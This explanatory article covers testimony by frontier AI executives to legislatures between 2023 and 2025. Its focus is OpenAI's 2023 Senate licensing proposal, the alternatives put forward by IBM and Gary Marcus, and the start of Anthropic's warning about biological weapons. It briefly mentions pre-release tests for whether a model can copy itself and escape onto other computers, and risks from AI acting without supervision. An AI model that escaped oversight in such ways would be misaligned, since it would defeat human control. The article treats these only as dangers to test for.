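# Testimony to legislatures by leaders and researchers of frontier AI companies, 2023–2025

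## How legislatures take evidence and who the AI companies sent

Between 2023 and 2025, legislatures in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia took evidence from executives and researchers at artificial intelligence (AI) companies. Most of these witnesses came from frontier AI companies, which train general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. Legislators wanted to know what the technology could do, what might go wrong and what rules it needed. Their interest grew quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

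These witnesses knew things about the models that hardly anyone outside their companies could know, but they also stood to earn more under some rules than under others. Legislators often had no independent way to check whether a piece of advice was based on that knowledge or on financial interest.

### A hearing in the US Congress

Congress does much of its work in committees, each made up of members from both parties and responsible for a subject such as commerce or the courts. Nobody can testify to a committee uninvited. Staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite people from one side only. Most people accept, since a hearing is a good place to publicise an opinion.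 A committee can compel a reluctant witness with a subpoena, a legal order to appear or to hand over documents, and anyone who defies one risks prosecution for contempt of Congress. Committees use subpoenas mostly in investigations and much less in hearings about possible legislation.

Committees often seat several witnesses together so that they can answer one another. The Senate Judiciary Committee's technology subcommittee did this with the heads of AI companies. The committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023) lists Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, on the same panel as the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

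Here, testimony means statements and answers that a witness gives a committee in person and that the committee keeps in its official record. Each witness also submits a written statement before the hearing. Senate rules generally require it at least a day ahead, and many committees want it earlier. Few committees limit its length, so a company can set out its proposals in full and have its lawyers and policy staff check every line. The Congressional Research Service's guide to witness testimony (2026) explains that the witness usually reads aloud a short summary of this statement at the hearing.

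Witnesses may then take an oath, though most committees rarely require one at legislative hearings. The Senate Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired its technology subcommittee, administered the oath on 16 May 2023 before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the committee's printed record of that hearing, includes the exchange.

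Senators question the witnesses in turn, commonly alternating between the parties by seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival. Staff often draft the questions. Several Senate committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until everyone present has had a turn, and the House of Representatives has a similar rule. Five minutes is short for a technical subject, because a witness who talks for three of them leaves time for perhaps one follow-up, and the next senator may change the topic.

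Some of the detail therefore arrives later, in answers to questions for the record, written questions that a legislator sends a witness after the hearing. Four senators sent Altman such questions in 2023, and the committee printed his replies with the transcript. A Senate committee has to put a transcript or recording of a public hearing online within 21 business days, but the printed volume takes longer, and the one for the May 2023 hearing came out in 2024. Committees can add almost any document to the volume, so a document's inclusion doesn't show that a senator read it. Blumenthal submitted letters from trade and professional bodies, the AI company Stability AI and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, as well as a report of more than 1,200 pages by an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy.

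### The legal risk of lying to Congress

Lying to Congress can be a crime whether or not the witness is under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) describes both offences. Section 1001 of title 18, the federal criminal code, applies even without an oath. It covers spoken or written false statements made "knowingly and willfully" on a material point. A statement is material if it is capable of influencing the body that hears it, even if nobody there believed it. Concealing a material fact also counts, but prosecutors must then prove that the witness had a legal duty to disclose it.

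For Congress, the section applies to investigations and reviews that a committee conducts under its own authority. The Congressional Research Service lists congressional hearings among the settings the section covers, though a defence lawyer could presumably argue that a general discussion of future rules is not an investigation.

Lying under oath is perjury under section 1621, which is harder to prove than a false statement under section 1001. Prosecutors need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and corroborating evidence. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* that a literally true answer is not perjury, even if it misleads. Both offences carry up to five years in prison. Courts have convicted companies as well as individuals under section 1001, but corporate convictions for perjury are rare or unknown.

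The oath therefore adds less than it seems to. Both laws are also hard to apply to most of what AI company witnesses came to say. A statement about which tests a company ran on a model last year can be plainly false, but a prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that a witness lied in forecasting what models will do in three years, or in saying that one form of regulation would work better than another. A witness who leaves out an inconvenient fact that nobody asked about is usually safe from prosecution.

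### A select committee inquiry in the UK Parliament

The nearest British equivalent is the select committee, a parliamentary committee that takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report to which the government replies. Some consist of elected members of the House of Commons, others of members of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber. The Institute for Government's *Select committees* explains that ministers and others on the government payroll cannot sit on them. A British hearing is normally one stage of an inquiry that may last for months, whereas a US hearing can stand alone.

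An inquiry usually opens with a call for evidence, a public notice listing the committee's questions and a deadline. Anyone may answer, and the committee publishes most of what it accepts. These submissions are written evidence, a term that also covers the statements US witnesses file. The committee then picks people to question in person, often from those who wrote in. The British call this questioning oral evidence. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* (2022) describes sessions of up to two hours with no slides and, in most cases, no opening statement. Committee staff brief witnesses a few days before the session and can tell them informally what members are likely to ask.

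Under the guidance, an organisation invited by a committee usually decides whom to send, although the committee can ask for a particular person. In 2023 Microsoft and Meta sent policy executives to the Lords, while the US Senate was hearing from chief executives and company presidents. A policy executive knows the company's position well but may know less about what happened in a training run.

Witnesses who cannot answer a question at the hearing may reply in writing afterwards. The committee then normally agrees a report with recommendations, and the government should respond within two months, though the Institute for Government notes that it often takes longer. The Lords inquiry into large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT, followed this process. Written evidence closed on 5 September 2023, Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha appeared on 21 November, and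 a minister appeared a week later. The UK Parliament's *Large language models* page lists the report, the government's response and later letters, including correspondence from the committee's chair to the responsible department in October 2024.

### Witnesses who stay away or mislead a UK committee

Select committees have the power to "send for persons, papers and records". The Commons has long given its committees this power. A Lords clerk told the House of Commons Committee of Privileges in *Select Committees and Contempts* (2021) that Lords committees received it only in 2008 and had not issued a summons by November 2021.

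The House of Commons has trouble enforcing its summonses. In 2018 a Commons committee summoned Dominic Cummings, who had run the campaign to leave the European Union, to its inquiry on disinformation. He refused, and refused again when the whole House ordered him to attend. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he became the prime minister's chief political adviser. *Will they come when you do call for them?* (Evans, 2021) recounts the case from the viewpoint of a former Commons clerk and concludes that a power is worth little if nobody can enforce it. At an October 2021 evidence session, the Privileges Committee's chair said that well-paid lawyers were telling clients to weigh only whether staying away would hurt their reputation more than turning up.

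UK committees have less power over people abroad. When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, declined to appear in 2018, the Commons committee conceded in a letter that he did not normally fall under Parliament's jurisdiction. DW's *UK Parliament threatens Zuckerberg with summons* reported that the committee threatened to summon him the next time he entered the country. That November, Mayhew (2018) wrote in *Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg turns down invitation* that he was still declining. Since most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the United States, UK committees depend largely on the companies' goodwill and fear of bad publicity. A willing witness can take part by video link if the committee agrees.

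In 2021 and again in 2022, the Privileges Committee proposed making it a criminal offence to ignore a committee's summons without reasonable excuse. Its inquiry closed on 30 May 2024, according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committees and Contempts* page. Parliament had not created the offence by then. Australia's parliament, which works in a similar way, has put its powers over witnesses into statute.

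Deliberately misleading a UK committee is a contempt of Parliament, which again means little more than a reprimand. In 2016 the Commons admonished two former News International witnesses for misleading a committee about phone hacking at the company's newspapers. A committee can put witnesses under oath, which exposes them to the law of perjury, but committees rarely do, and Evans writes that nobody had ever used the offence. Parliamentary privilege, the legal immunity that covers Parliament's proceedings, also generally prevents anyone from suing or prosecuting a witness over evidence given to a committee. An AI executive who lied to a UK committee would most likely face embarrassment and a vote of disapproval, whereas one who lied to Congress could in principle go to prison.

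Witnesses can also attend but disclose very little. Damian Collins, who chaired the committee that pursued Cummings and Zuckerberg, told the Committee of Privileges that witnesses in many of his sessions had declined to disclose information they called commercially sensitive. Committees can formally insist on an answer, but they rarely do.

### What a committee can do with the evidence

A US committee can use what it hears to write a bill, amend the bill and send it to the full Senate or House. The two chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Most hearings produce no law. A UK select committee has even less power over legislation because it cannot introduce or amend bills. It can make recommendations, which the government can reject.

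Members can also use hearings to draw out facts that a company would not have volunteered, and to press it to change its conduct without waiting for a statute. Hearings put a company's position on record, so if its chief executive asks for a rule in one year and opposes it two years later, any legislator or journalist can compare the two transcripts.

### The companies and their interests

OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from businesses that pay to build on its models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sells access to its Claude models, largely to businesses. Both keep their main models on servers they control, and both need very large sums from investors to train the next ones.

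The other four have older businesses to protect. Google DeepMind is the AI laboratory of Google, which makes most of its money from advertising and uses the laboratory's models in its search engine and cloud services. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it gains when customers use more AI. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, depends on advertising. In these years it released its Llama systems as open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone could run or alter them. A rule that made developers control every later use of a model would have burdened Meta especially heavily. Nvidia designs the chips on which most of these companies train their models. It profits when more customers build AI and loses sales when the US government restricts exports to China.

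Their main appearances, with one important written submission, were these:

| Date | Legislature and committee | Witness | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate, Judiciary subcommittee on technology | Sam Altman, OpenAI | Licensing of powerful models |
| 25 July 2023 | US Senate, same subcommittee | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Biological weapons and testing |
| 12 September 2023 | US Senate, same subcommittee | Brad Smith, Microsoft; William Dally, Nvidia | Proposed AI legislation |
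| 19 September 2023 | US Senate, Intelligence Committee | Yann LeCun, Meta | National security and open models |
| 8 November 2023 | UK House of Lords, Communications and Digital Committee | Owen Larter, Microsoft; Rob Sherman, Meta | Large language models |
| 21 November 2023 | UK House of Lords, same committee | Google DeepMind | Large language models |
| December 2023 | UK House of Lords, same committee | OpenAI (written evidence) | Copyright and training data |
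| 11 September 2024 | Australian Senate, Select Committee on Adopting AI | Melinda Claybaugh, Meta | Use of public posts for training |
| 8 May 2025 | US Senate, Commerce Committee | Sam Altman, OpenAI; Brad Smith, Microsoft | Competition with China and regulation |
| 25 June 2025 | US House, Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark, Anthropic | China and AI |
| 17 December 2025 | US House, Homeland Security subcommittees | Logan Graham, Anthropic | AI and cyberattacks |

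### The rules under discussion

A few regulatory ideas came up repeatedly. The most demanding was licensing, which would require developers to get a government permit to build or release certain models. The government could withdraw the permit if the developer broke its conditions. Pre-release testing is less demanding. Someone, possibly the company itself, checks a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a weapon, before the developer makes it available. In an independent audit, outside experts check whether a model or its developer meets a stated standard, so the result depends heavily on who writes the standard and how much access the auditors get.

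Each of these needs some way to decide which models it covers. One option is a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A compute threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the amount of computation before training begins. But it is a crude measure of danger, because developers keep learning to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

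The choice among these rules shifts money between companies. If a licence requires a testing team, outside auditors and a year of legal work, a company with billions in revenue can pay for them, but a start-up with twenty employees may give up. Critics of the industry's proposals feared regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to regulate. A high compute threshold weakens that objection because it exempts small developers, but the biggest companies can also lobby over where the threshold is set. A legislator can't settle the matter by asking whether a witness's company would benefit, because a company may back a rule both because it thinks the danger is real and because its rivals would find it harder to afford.

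## OpenAI's proposal for licensing, US Senate, May 2023

Altman testified on 16 May 2023 at the first of a series of AI hearings that Blumenthal planned with Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican. The other two witnesses were Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and was well known for criticising the field's methods. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, thirteen senators, four of them from outside the subcommittee, questioned the witnesses in seven-minute rounds. The hearing lasted nearly three hours.

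Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act on social media in time, and several of his colleagues blamed Section 230, a 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. They didn't want to be late again, so they were likely to welcome a chief executive who asked for rules.

### Altman's three-part plan

OpenAI gave the clearest version of its proposal in answer to a question from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might regulate it anyway and do damage, and that some people in the field might use it to kill everyone. Then he asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms.

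Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities. The agency could revoke licences and would ensure that developers met safety standards. Second, he proposed basing those standards on tests for dangerous capabilities that a model would have to pass before release. He gave the example of testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Third, he would require independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, who would check whether a model met the stated thresholds, including its percentage score on particular questions.

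OpenAI had already tried something like the self-replication test. In written testimony to the committee, Altman (2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*) said that before OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, it let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, do a preliminary check of the model's ability to carry out certain actions on its own.

In his opening remarks, Altman had suggested licensing and testing for both the development and the release of powerful models. An agency could base a release permit on a model's test results, but it would have to decide on a training permit before there was a model to test. For that decision it would need other criteria, such as the developer's security or its plans for stopping a training run that goes wrong, and Altman did not tell the senators what those criteria would be.

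Altman was clearer about when licensing should apply. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for such a vast technology. Altman replied that he wanted one for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, rather than for what the models of 2023 could do. He said this might take a long time. OpenAI's existing products would therefore probably have needed no licence. That makes it harder to accuse the company of seeking immediate protection from its rivals, but it also means that Altman was volunteering for a requirement that would affect OpenAI later, if at all.

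### Where the line would fall

Any such law must define the models it covers. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman to "take a stab at it". Altman said the easiest way was a compute threshold, which Congress would have to adjust over time, for example by lowering it as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred capability thresholds, which would be harder to write but more accurate. The law would list certain abilities, and any model with them would need a licence.

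Ossoff asked which abilities Altman meant. Altman wanted to send a considered answer later, but Ossoff reminded him that he was only giving an opinion. Altman then offered two examples: a model that can persuade or manipulate people, or influence what they do or believe, and a model that could help create novel biological agents.

The first example is very broad. Earlier in the hearing, Marcus had described an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views, so a literal reading might have covered chatbots already on the market. Altman had told Hirono minutes before that he did not mean to license those. The biological example is narrower and easier to test, but a developer can test for that capability only once at least an early form of the model exists, whereas it can estimate computation before training. A law that licensed training by capability alone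 would therefore leave a company unsure whether it needed a license until it had already done some of the training.

Altman also wanted to avoid burdening small companies, independent researchers and open-source projects. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that Congress should not impose requirements that a company like his could meet but a smaller one could not. Smaller developers would still have to follow some rules, he said, because a small model can also do great harm. Whether a model needed a licence would depend on what it could do, whoever had built it. A sufficiently capable open-source model would presumably have needed one too, but nobody asked him how an agency could withdraw a licence for a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

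### What Altman put in writing

Altman was more cautious in his written statement, where he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. Registration would only require a developer to tell the government about a model, while a licensing agency could refuse permission. He also asked for testing inside and outside the company before release, publication of the results, and a process for many kinds of experts to keep the standards up to date. He did not propose a new US agency in the statement.

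During the questioning, others raised the idea of an agency before Altman did. Marcus told Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, that the country probably needed a Cabinet-level organisation for AI. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, the full committee's senior Republican, then asked Altman whether he agreed that an agency was the simplest and most effective answer. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about it. When Kennedy later asked Altman what reforms he proposed, Altman listed the agency first.

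Kennedy had also asked Altman for details of the tests, and he followed up after the hearing with questions for the record. These requested a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and a specific list of tests a model has to pass before deployment. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, answered the first request on 22 June by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, a document OpenAI had already published on the model's risks and the company's efforts to reduce them.

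In response to the second request, he described how OpenAI made its own decisions. It tested completely new models extensively and small changes to old ones less. A safety board reviewed models that were likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. Sometimes OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of requests in some risk category that a model should refuse. At other times it asked whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" to a reasonably stable point. This was probably an honest account of an immature science, and he noted that several laboratories were still working on standard evaluations. But he gave no list of tests and no pass marks, which Kennedy had asked for and an agency would have needed.

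Kennedy and Durbin had each asked what Congress should put into law, and Altman sent them the same paragraphs. OpenAI supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. A licence holder might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt up-to-date safeguards. Altman left open how to define the models and how to avoid burdening smaller firms. In his written advice on legislation, he mentioned neither a new agency nor independent audits, two of the three reforms he had proposed to Kennedy five weeks earlier. The committee did not print any fuller list of capabilities that OpenAI may have sent Ossoff.

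Congress could decide without OpenAI's help whether to create an agency and how to fund it. It knew much less about which AI abilities were dangerous, how to measure them and what score should stop a release, and OpenAI's expertise was most useful on those questions. Altman offered only a few examples and an already public document to help answer them.

### IBM and rules on uses

IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach it called "precision regulation". Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, wrote that a worker can use the same wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, but the rules for those products don't depend mainly on the wrench. Likewise, IBM argued, a chatbot that recommends restaurants should face lighter rules than a system that helps a bank decide on loans.

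The government would say which uses are high-risk. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, and publish technical information about models and their training data. For high-risk uses, they would also have to assess the effects on the public, including by testing for bias. Montgomery said it would be a serious error to drop this approach because of the new generative systems. She told Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, that the EU's draft AI Act was based on much the same idea.

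Rules on uses have advantages. Regulators already know what unfair lending or hiring looks like, and as Montgomery pointed out, a company that discriminates is responsible whether it relied on a person or a program. But such rules are hard to write for general-purpose tools. Hirono said the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so she did not see how a law could sort its uses in advance. The rules are even less suited to the dangers Altman had mentioned, because a ban on using a model to help make a biological weapon does little to stop a person who already intends to break the law.

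Montgomery faced harder questioning than Altman. When Graham asked whether the country needed an agency to regulate the technology, she said she didn't think so, and he repeatedly cut off her explanation. Asked about licences, she conceded that some tools might need one. She agreed with Coons that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers. Later Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, asked whether she could imagine a need for a nimble, specialised agency, and she answered "absolutely". When he asked whether Congress should design one, she said yes, but spoke mainly of ensuring Congress had the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand new risks.

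Montgomery (2023) was firmer in her written answers of 5 June, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*. She wanted existing agencies to enforce the rules, without a new right for individuals to sue (a private right of action). She saw no need for a new liability framework and asked for federal law to override state laws (preemption). At the hearing, Blumenthal had said that her idea of a duty of care fitted a private right of action, and she had replied "that's exactly right". She may have been agreeing only with the part about a duty of care, but a senator who relied on that reply would have misjudged IBM's position.

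Each company that testified had proposed a kind of regulation it could accept. IBM's plan suited its business because it sells AI tools to other companies, and rules on uses would fall largely on the customers who use them. According to the written answers, rules should target the organisations that deploy systems to the public. IBM's interest in such rules doesn't make the wrench argument wrong, and the company had been making that argument for years before ChatGPT.

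### Marcus and a review modelled on the FDA

Marcus, who had no frontier model to sell, told Kennedy that he wanted a safety review before AI systems were widely deployed, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. He also asked for a monitoring agency that could recall systems after release, and public funding for research into more trustworthy AI.

Under Marcus's scheme, a company would have to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. In June, Marcus (2023) explained in *Replies to Senate Queries* that outside experts would examine the safety case and could demand more data. Small deployments for research would need little more than registration. At the hearing, he worried most about systems that companies release to about 100 million people without external review.

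Altman's threshold for licensing depended on what a model can do, and Marcus's on how many people use it. A rule based on the number of users would have covered ChatGPT immediately, along with the harms Marcus had described, such as bad medical advice and invented accusations. It is less suited to the rarer dangers in Altman's plan, because a model that can help to design a pathogen may be dangerous with only a hundred users. The two men also meant different things by "licensing". Altman meant permission that an agency could withdraw, while Marcus, in his written answers, asked for all deployed generative systems to be licensed and watermarked so that people could trace harm to its source.

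Welch asked the witnesses what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman worried that it might slow American companies and let China move ahead, or burden small firms with costs that only large ones could afford. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture. He said weak regulation could look like action but do nothing except keep out small companies.

Altman had therefore named the main economic objection to his own proposal. His threshold was meant to address this objection but does so only in part. A start-up far below the threshold would be exempt, but one trying to catch up with OpenAI would eventually have to cross it and then meet an agency's standards, which the leading companies had probably helped to write.

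### A friendly reception

Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not remember companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". He was referring to both OpenAI and IBM, although IBM had come partly to argue against regulating the technology itself. Fortune (2023) opened its story that day with Altman's call for government intervention.

Graham said that nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it. He asked Altman whether AI tools should need a licence, whether an agency should oversee them and whether it should be able to revoke licences. Altman clearly agreed to all three, but Graham then turned to China and military drones without asking what an applicant would have to prove.

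Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. He offered to recommend other people, although his company would be the leading candidate for a licence from the agency he was offering to help staff. The offer was still reasonable, because in 2023 most people who knew how to test frontier models worked for the companies that built them or had close ties to those companies.

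Some of the senators' trust in Altman came from meetings outside the hearing. Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting senators privately to help guide their work. He later told Altman that, having talked to him privately, he agreed that Altman cared "deeply and intensely" about the risks. Booker, who had also met Altman beforehand, called him "a bit of a unicorn" and praised his values. Even Marcus, who had said in his opening statement that the companies' plan amounted to asking for trust, told the senators that, sitting next to Altman, he found his sincerity obvious.

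Altman may well have been sincere, but a senator couldn't judge from his sincerity whether a licence would reduce the danger or who would gain from it. There is also no transcript of the private meetings, so nobody who wasn't there can check what Altman said or what persuaded the senators.

### Captured agencies and the alternative of lawsuits

Hawley doubted that an agency would work. He said that over the past hundred years, agencies had usually come under the control of the interests they were supposed to regulate. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He said Congress could create a federal right for anyone harmed by generative AI to sue, alone or in a class action.

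Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people couldn't sue OpenAI already. He said he would welcome clearer laws. He was more guarded in his written answer to Durbin. He wanted developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users to share responsibility according to what each controls. He warned that liability rules that were too strict would lead companies to restrict what their models could do, which would harm free speech and education, and that rules that were too lax could let companies profit while society bore the harm.

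Marcus thought lawsuits should remain available but would be too slow, since a case can take ten years or more. He also doubted that they could deal with mass-produced misinformation, because existing law might not apply to billions of separate items. Hawley replied that the threat of being sued was powerful in itself, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. A company may indeed change a product to avoid a judgment that is still years away. But damages are little use after the kind of catastrophe that Altman wanted licensing to prevent. Congress could have kept lawsuits and also created a licensing agency, since the two would do different jobs.

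Blumenthal praised Altman but shared some of Hawley's doubts. He had spent most of his career in law enforcement, including twenty years as Connecticut's attorney general. He said Congress could create ten new agencies and achieve nothing if it didn't give them money and scientific expertise, because the companies' scientists would "run circles around them". He said there were five failures for every success in government regulation, and warned that rules can help big companies get bigger.

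Booker asked Altman about the concentration of power in a few companies. Altman expected only a small number of companies to develop the most advanced models, because of the resources that training requires. He saw this as a danger, but also as a benefit, since the government would have fewer companies to watch. He said others would share in the gains by building products on OpenAI's models. Booker wasn't convinced, saying he had heard earlier promises that technology would spread power more widely and had seen them fail.

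Durbin was just as doubtful about Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Threats Confront Eager Congress Grappling With Learning Curve* quoted him that week as saying it would be "amazing if we do something". That September, Blumenthal and Hawley included licensing in a proposed legislative framework, which Congress did not enact. Smith (2023) gave Microsoft's views on the framework in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. Altman later moved away from licensing. Tech Policy Press saw a "notable shift in posture" when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. By June 2026 he was urging Congress to fund government testing and to reject approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

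### Altman's stake in OpenAI

After the joke about running the agency, Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI," which made him appear to have nothing to gain. Kennedy was surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent.

Altman did not tell the senators that he had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he had once led. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he confirmed the interest in court in May 2026, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged him over the omission, according to The Mendocino Voice.

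Altman has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. Tech Brew reported that his lawyers accused Molo of making "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" in the cross-examination. If "equity" means shares in a person's own name, Altman's 2023 answer was literally true and so not perjury, and Kennedy did not ask about indirect holdings. A share in an investor's holding may also be worth much less than a founder's usual stake.

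Still, Altman could have mentioned it in one more sentence. The senators may also have given his answer too much weight. A chief executive who owns no shares still has his job, reputation and influence tied to the company's success, and OpenAI's investors had plenty of money at stake whatever Altman owned.

### The nonprofit and the profit caps

OpenAI's structure seemed to settle that second worry, though Marcus had doubts. In his written statement, Altman said that a nonprofit fully controlled the company's for-profit business and that "binding legal commitments" capped the profits of investors and employees. The nonprofit would keep the rest for the benefit of humanity. Booker wanted more people to know about the arrangement, so he asked Altman to explain it at the hearing. Marcus said that "missions drift" and described OpenAI as largely beholden to Microsoft.

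OpenAI ended the caps in October 2025, less than two and a half years after the hearing. It gave its investors ordinary shares and turned the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the company's board and received a stake of about 26 percent. By May 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). A month later OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a possible stock market listing, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026).

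Musk's lawyers argued at the trial that the charity had become a shell. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had not known of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised it would remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was attacking a rival of his own AI company, PBS reported. Altman denied Musk's charge that he had tried to "steal a charity" and told the court he hoped the nonprofit would do even better as OpenAI did well, according to DW.

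Altman's description of OpenAI's structure was accurate when he gave it, and he did not promise the senators that the structure would last. But he was asking them to plan for AI that might be many years away, and a company can change its structure in that time. The profit caps were therefore a weak reason to trust OpenAI's advice.

### Advertising

Ossoff warned Altman that companies whose revenue depends on screen time design their products to keep people, including children, using them. Altman answered that OpenAI did not depend on advertising or design its systems to maximise engagement. He said it was so short of the chips that run its models that it would rather people used the models less. He had told Hawley much the same. The chip shortage was a weak assurance, because a shortage ends when a company buys more chips.

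Booker then asked whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertisements. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, though he said he liked charging subscriptions. In his answers for the record, Altman wrote "We do not sell ads" without repeating the caveat he had given Booker, and said that OpenAI did not build user profiles or try to maximise the time people spent on its products.

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, starting with adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. The company said it would label the advertisements, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers, and not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Altman had cited the lack of advertising to reassure senators who feared a repeat of social media. The plan made OpenAI less different from social media companies in this respect, although it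 broke no promise, given his answer to Booker.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The European Parliament was finishing its version of the AI Act when Altman asked the Senate for licensing. On 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the law but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave.

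In June Billy Perrigo reported in TIME (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*) that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves, because it believed the risk came from particular uses. He based the report on documents he had obtained from the European Commission. The text that the European Parliament approved that month did not classify all general-purpose systems as high-risk, although it put some duties on their developers. OpenAI told TIME that it had commented on the draft at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

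OpenAI could hold both positions, since GPT-3 was much weaker than the future systems Altman wanted to license, and the company had sent its comments before it released ChatGPT. Yet its argument in Brussels was close to the one IBM's Montgomery made in Washington, which senators treated as the alternative to Altman's. The strict duties OpenAI opposed in 2022 were in a bill that EU lawmakers were still negotiating and would have applied to a product it was already selling, while the licence it supported in 2023 was for models it had not yet built, under a law that nobody had drafted. The senators could not ask Altman about the documents at the May hearing because TIME published its report five weeks later.

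## Anthropic's warning about biological weapons, US Senate, July 2023

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman asked for a licensing agency, Dario Amodei warned Blumenthal's subcommittee that AI might soon help many more people carry out biological attacks. Amodei had worked with Altman at OpenAI before leaving and co-founding Anthropic. He testified alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had pioneered deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, had spent most of the previous decade studying how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

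Four days earlier, seven companies, including Anthropic, had made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing and security. Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but said they were vague and unenforceable. He had already decided that the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he wanted the witnesses to help him write laws.

### Risks now, soon and later

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, were already present or imminent. Medium-term risks would come in two to three years, once models were good enough at science and engineering for people to use them to cause large-scale destruction. Long-term risks would come from systems that act with little human supervision, and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole.

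Amodei focused his opening remarks on medium-term risks, which he thought were imminent and severe. He considered long-term risks too abstract for lawmakers to tackle directly, and hoped that working on the nearer dangers would help prepare them for the later ones.

The senators sometimes treated these periods as the same. Blumenthal said all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, and cited their warnings about viruses and toxic chemicals. Amodei answered that the biological risks were likely in two to three years and that truly autonomous models would take longer, though maybe not much longer. Bengio said superhuman AI could take a few years or a couple of decades.

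Amodei got his dates by extending a trend. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and efficiency doubled every year. Together these imply growth of about six to twenty times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. This growth is in what goes into training, and Amodei gave no formula for converting it into skill at biology.

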